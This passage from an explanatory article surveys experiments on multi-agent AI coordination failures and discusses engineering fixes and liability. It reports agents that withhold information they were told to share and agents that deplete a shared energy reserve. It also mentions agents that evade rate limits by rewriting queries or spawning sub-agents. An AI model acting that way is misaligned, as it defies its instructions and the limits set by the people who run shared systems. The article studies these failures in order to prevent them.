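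GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better than that when each agent had its own random identifier. When all four agents shared one identifier, about 90 percent of the groups chose unanimously, compared with about 20 percent expected by chance. The loss rose to around 0.2, worse than if no agent had ever taken part.

The models behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and took part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. Each agent therefore took part about a third of the time, and a test of any one agent would have found nothing wrong. But agents with the same identifier all made the same choice.

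The restart game shows how much this could matter, although applying the finding to the game is an inference. Suppose both agents use the same incident number to decide whether to restart, and each restarts a quarter of the time. They restart together in a quarter of incidents and both wait in the rest, so the average result is −2.5 instead of 1.25. Although each agent follows the best policy exactly, together they do worse than two agents that never act.

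The researchers also told the agents to choose randomly and independently. This reduced the problem, but 61 and 69 percent of the groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous. Giving each agent its own random number worked much better. All three models in that test followed the number in all 768 answers.

In the server experiment, private numbers had a more mixed effect. Giving each agent a different number, without instructions for using it, raised completed jobs to 7.25 with both GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini. When every agent in a group received the same number, Sol completed 5.1 jobs, fewer than with no number. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents kept choosing server A whatever numbers they received, and spread their requests only when Ezaki and colleagues gave them an explicit rule that sent agents with low numbers to server B.

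An incomplete rule could do harm. One version told agents with low numbers to use B and let the rest choose. With GPT-6 Luna, many of the agents left to choose also moved to B, and the group completed 5.25 jobs instead of 6.25.

### What a best response requires

Agents that best-respond to one another can still produce these failures, because each would need to know what the others are choosing, and they all choose at the same moment. If eight agents choose server A, the ninth should choose B, where it is certain to succeed, over A, where it has a two-thirds chance. But if all nine guess that the others will choose A and so choose B, they complete two jobs.

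No single agent has this information. In the canary case, the release agent would have needed to know that a repair was about to happen. A lock, a schedule or a notice from the infrastructure can provide that information. Assuming that every agent already has it comes close to assuming that the agents are coordinated, which alignment was supposed to achieve.

A weaker standard is that each agent responds as well as it can to what the others will probably do. This is realistic, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. In the restart game, suppose each agent restarts a quarter of the time. Restarting is then worth 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 10 = 1.25 on average, and waiting is worth 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. Neither agent can improve the result by changing only its own policy, which makes this a Nash equilibrium, but together they get 1.25 instead of 5. Team theory likewise distinguishes rules that are each the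 best reply to the others from rules that are best for the team.

Actual models don't reliably choose best responses. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), Gemini Pro agents that had to maximise their own immediate gain did settle at the Nash equilibrium of a game about dividing a resource. But in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), where players pay into a common pool and may lose their savings if the pool misses its target, most models paid roughly their fair share at every level of risk, even when there was none. Paying a fair share when the risk was high was therefore a fixed habit rather than a response to the risk. Information about the other agents doesn't necessarily change such habits. When Ezaki and colleagues told the Haiku agents how many others were competing for the servers, every agent still chose A.

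### When goals conflict

Agents that work for different owners may not share a goal. Economists and computer scientists study this with congestion games, in which each user picks a route or a server and the delay depends on how many others pick the same one.

Suppose a slow server always takes one second, while a fast server's time in seconds equals the share of agents using it. The fast server takes half a second if half the agents use it and a full second if they all do. It is never slower than the slow server, so every selfish agent uses it and waits one second. If half the agents used the slow server instead, they would still wait one second, but the others would wait half a second, and the average wait would be 0.75 seconds.

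The price of anarchy is the average delay when every agent chooses selfishly, divided by the lowest possible average delay. Here it is 1 ÷ 0.75, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that it never exceeds 4/3 when delays grow in a straight line with the load. It can be much higher when delays rise steeply near capacity, as they do on real servers. If the fast server's delay were the tenth power of its share of the agents, the ratio would be about 3.5.

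More information or better reasoning wouldn't help here, because every agent already knows everything and is choosing correctly for its owner. The server owner has to change the agents' options, for instance with a charge or a quota. In the restart game, by contrast, the agents want the same thing but can't tell which of them should act.

In experiments, agents that share a resource sometimes produce worse outcomes than selfishness alone would explain. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, let four copies of a model draw on a shared energy reserve that refills itself, but more slowly once it runs low. Each agent had to maintain its own electricity supply. It could cut its demand or use a private battery, but it couldn't communicate with the others or see what they took. The researchers tested small models from the GPT and Gemini families, along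 with Grok 4.3.

All three preserved the reserve when energy was plentiful. When total demand was 1.2 times the reserve's maximum refill rate, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times that rate. Within five to seven rounds, the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refills fastest, and the agents' own supply later fell.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this a "system-level alignment failure", in which individually harmless actions combine through a shared environment to cause avoidable harm. But they calculated that selfish users would have preserved the reserve if they had valued each round 95 percent as much as the one before. So the agents were also shortsighted in pursuing their own goal. As the researchers say, tests of single responses would have missed the failure, but a long test of one agent managing its own reserve might have revealed some of it.

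One agent's restraint also doesn't protect a resource from the others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that among agents from different organisations, one that respects a shared resource quickly loses out to those that don't. It concludes that the organisations need limits enforced by a common authority.

### Do stronger models coordinate better?

Hammond and colleagues expect failures among agents with the same goal to become less common as models get better at communicating and reasoning about other agents. They don't expect this when the agents' goals conflict, because more capable agents may also be better at pursuing their owners' interests at others' expense.

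Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested the easier case. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks for 20 rounds, and each held information that the others needed. The agents lost nothing by sharing it, and all had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. The table gives the results for six of the eight models, as a percentage of what perfect cooperation would achieve. In two further versions, ordinary software handled either the requests for information or the replies.

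| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes all requests | Software answers all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 did much worse than the weaker o3-mini. It could do the work, reaching 95 percent when software answered its requests, but it failed when it had to answer other agents' requests. Across all eight models, results had almost no correlation with general ability (0.16), although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

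The study doesn't show that aligned agents fail together, because agents that withhold information from a group they were told to help aren't following their instructions. This is a fault in the individual agent, and a fairly simple change can correct it. A small reward for sharing improved the models that withheld information. Explicit instructions to ask, share and submit roughly doubled the results of the models that struggled with the work itself. All the models date from 2025.

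*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to the restart game. Two copies of a model played a single round without communicating, each knowing the other was the same model. The researchers scored the pairs from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same policy. On that scale, restarting with probability 1/4 would score 0 and a rule naming who acts would score 1.

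Open-weight models did worst in games where the two players had to choose different actions. Several scored below −0.5 because both copies tended to pick the same action. Model size made little consistent difference. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did far better, and Gemini achieved the best joint result in five of the seven types of game. The researchers queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If the models could see those labels, the stronger ones may have used them as a convention for choosing different actions, though the study doesn't establish this. To limit costs, the researchers tested only open-weight models in the team games, which had two teams of two or three agents each. Most of those teams did worse than the equilibrium when they had three actions to choose from.

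Longer tasks are even harder. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), agents had to gather resources, develop tools and build things together. Most models achieved about 6 percent of the possible total. Gemini 3.1 Pro got further but completed only 7 percent of the joint construction tasks.

Some results on shared resources suggest the opposite. Mori and Johnson found that larger models overloaded a scarce resource more often than smaller ones. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* reports that varied, learning agents did worse than simple ones when the resource had room for fewer than about half of them, and better when it had room for more. But the simple agents requested the resource at random, with a probability equal to its capacity divided by the number of agents. The designer needed both numbers to set that probability,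 and the learning agents knew neither, so part of the difference comes from information built into the simple agents.

Capability seems to help most when agents can communicate or have something that distinguishes them from each other. Without instructions, Sol used its private numbers effectively and Haiku didn't. But when every agent had the same input, Sol and Opus crowded onto one server just as Haiku did. None of these experiments tested the newest models on live infrastructure, where agents could also look up each other's recent changes.

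### Testing the agent or testing the system

Hammond and colleagues argue that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can produce disastrous results, so safety research has to cover how agents interact. Reid and colleagues reach the same conclusion for agents inside a single company, writing that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". A company can control every agent and still give them different goals, because each department automates its own work. Farahbakhsh and colleagues' theorem on metastable faults is a formal counterpart to this argument. It concerns parts that each recover alone but can keep one another from recovering.

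The opposing view is that many of these failures require ordinary engineering rather than a new theory of alignment. Yang and colleagues would treat many of them as concurrency problems, which database designers solved long ago. In the restart game, a lock that allows only one restart at a time prevents the harmful outcome, whatever the agents' values. The AWS outage of October 2025 involved no AI agents, and its remedies were better checks and limits.

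Better agents could also do much of this work themselves. Before restarting a service, an agent could check for recent activity by other agents, announce its plan and wait for objections. Lyu and colleagues found that when the infrastructure notified agents of a conflicting change, a low-cost model misjudged the notice in only 5 percent of trials.

The engineering argument is convincing about remedies, but it doesn't show that per-agent alignment is enough. A lock is part of the infrastructure, and testing a single agent won't reveal that it is missing. Someone has to examine what several agents can do to the same service at once. It matters more that a company assigns this work to someone than whether it calls the work alignment or reliability engineering.

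### What better single agents could add

Training can teach an agent restraint when it doesn't know what others are doing, which protects against harm but doesn't get the work done. In the restart game, if the penalty for two simultaneous restarts is 1,000 instead of 10, the best policy is to restart only about 0.5 percent of the time. The average result is then 0.025, and the service stays down 99 percent of the time. A rule naming who acts still yields 5, so the rule adds more when the penalty is higher.

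An agent can also learn to report conflicts. If the repair agent in the canary case had told the release team about the canary it found, someone could have compared the images before the release.

Agents could learn to check shared notes again before they finish, though they may need a reminder. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents a shared store of notes. When the instructions included a line about checking again, nearly every GPT-6 Astra agent looked at the list of notes again after its partner had written something, but none did without that line. Models almost always read another agent's note once they had seen it in the list, so the difficulty was looking at the right time.

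Training could also strengthen agents' respect for rate limits. An agent that receives an overload error should wait instead of rewriting its query or starting sub-agents to get around the limit. Developers can test this with a single agent and a simulated database that refuses its requests.

Yang and colleagues suggest training models on examples of conflicts, which they expect to make agents better at anticipating and resolving them. This training requires suitable data and computing time. Instructions in the prompt require fewer resources but provide only limited and brittle guarantees, according to Yang and colleagues.

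Tests of a single agent can sometimes predict a group's behaviour if they measure how often the agent makes each choice. Ezaki and colleagues gave a model the same final-round situation many times and recorded how often it chose each server. From those frequencies alone, they predicted how many jobs a group would complete. In the 34 situations where the choices varied, the predictions missed the actual average by only 0.056 jobs. The frequencies showed that agents would crowd onto the same servers, even though no single answer was wrong. Because the test needs only one agent, a developer could run it before deploying a thousand copies.

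The method worked because the agents were copies of one model that chose at the same moment. It wouldn't have predicted the canary failure, which came from two different tasks and the order of their steps. Testing agents from different developers together is harder to arrange, and Hammond and colleagues note that commercial secrecy may hinder it. An agent also can't learn from training which role it has today, how much capacity is left, or what another company's agent is about to do. It has to get that information from outside while it is working.

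### Who answers for a joint failure

Hammond and colleagues describe two legal difficulties in assigning responsibility when no single agent made a mistake. First, liability often depends on someone having failed to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended the harm or should have expected it, both may escape liability, and there are few court decisions on what they should expect. Second, even when it is clear who answers for each agent, a court still has to divide responsibility among the responsible parties. Joint and several liability could help, since it lets an injured party recover full damages from any one of them, who can then seek contributions from the others.

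But even when an agent makes no error, the people around it may have made one. In the canary case, someone gave two agents permission to change the same cluster without providing any way to coordinate them. Whether that was reasonable care depends partly on what was known at the time. As more experiments and incident reports describe such failures, companies will find it harder to argue that they couldn't have expected them. This is an inference about how courts may reason, since these sources include no ruling on such a case.

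Within one company, the team that runs the shared infrastructure is best placed to take responsibility for joint failures. It grants the permissions, can record every agent's changes, and can add locks or limits that no agent's owner could impose on the others. Owners should still be responsible for what their own agents do, including whether the agents stay within those limits and report what they rely on. This division works only if each agent has its own account.

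Leaving responsibility with everyone is risky. Hammond and colleagues compare it to the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help when others are present. Likewise, in the restart game, an agent that knew it was alone would always restart the service, but two agents following their best common policy leave it down in 56 percent of cases.

No single team controls the infrastructure when the agents belong to different companies. Hammond and colleagues propose giving agents identifiers, so that others can trace their actions, and creating ways to undo those actions. The companies would still have to agree in advance, by contract or under regulation, on who may stop the agents and who pays for the damage. A cloud provider can enforce such terms on its own systems, but it can't settle a dispute between two customers whose agents each followed the rules.
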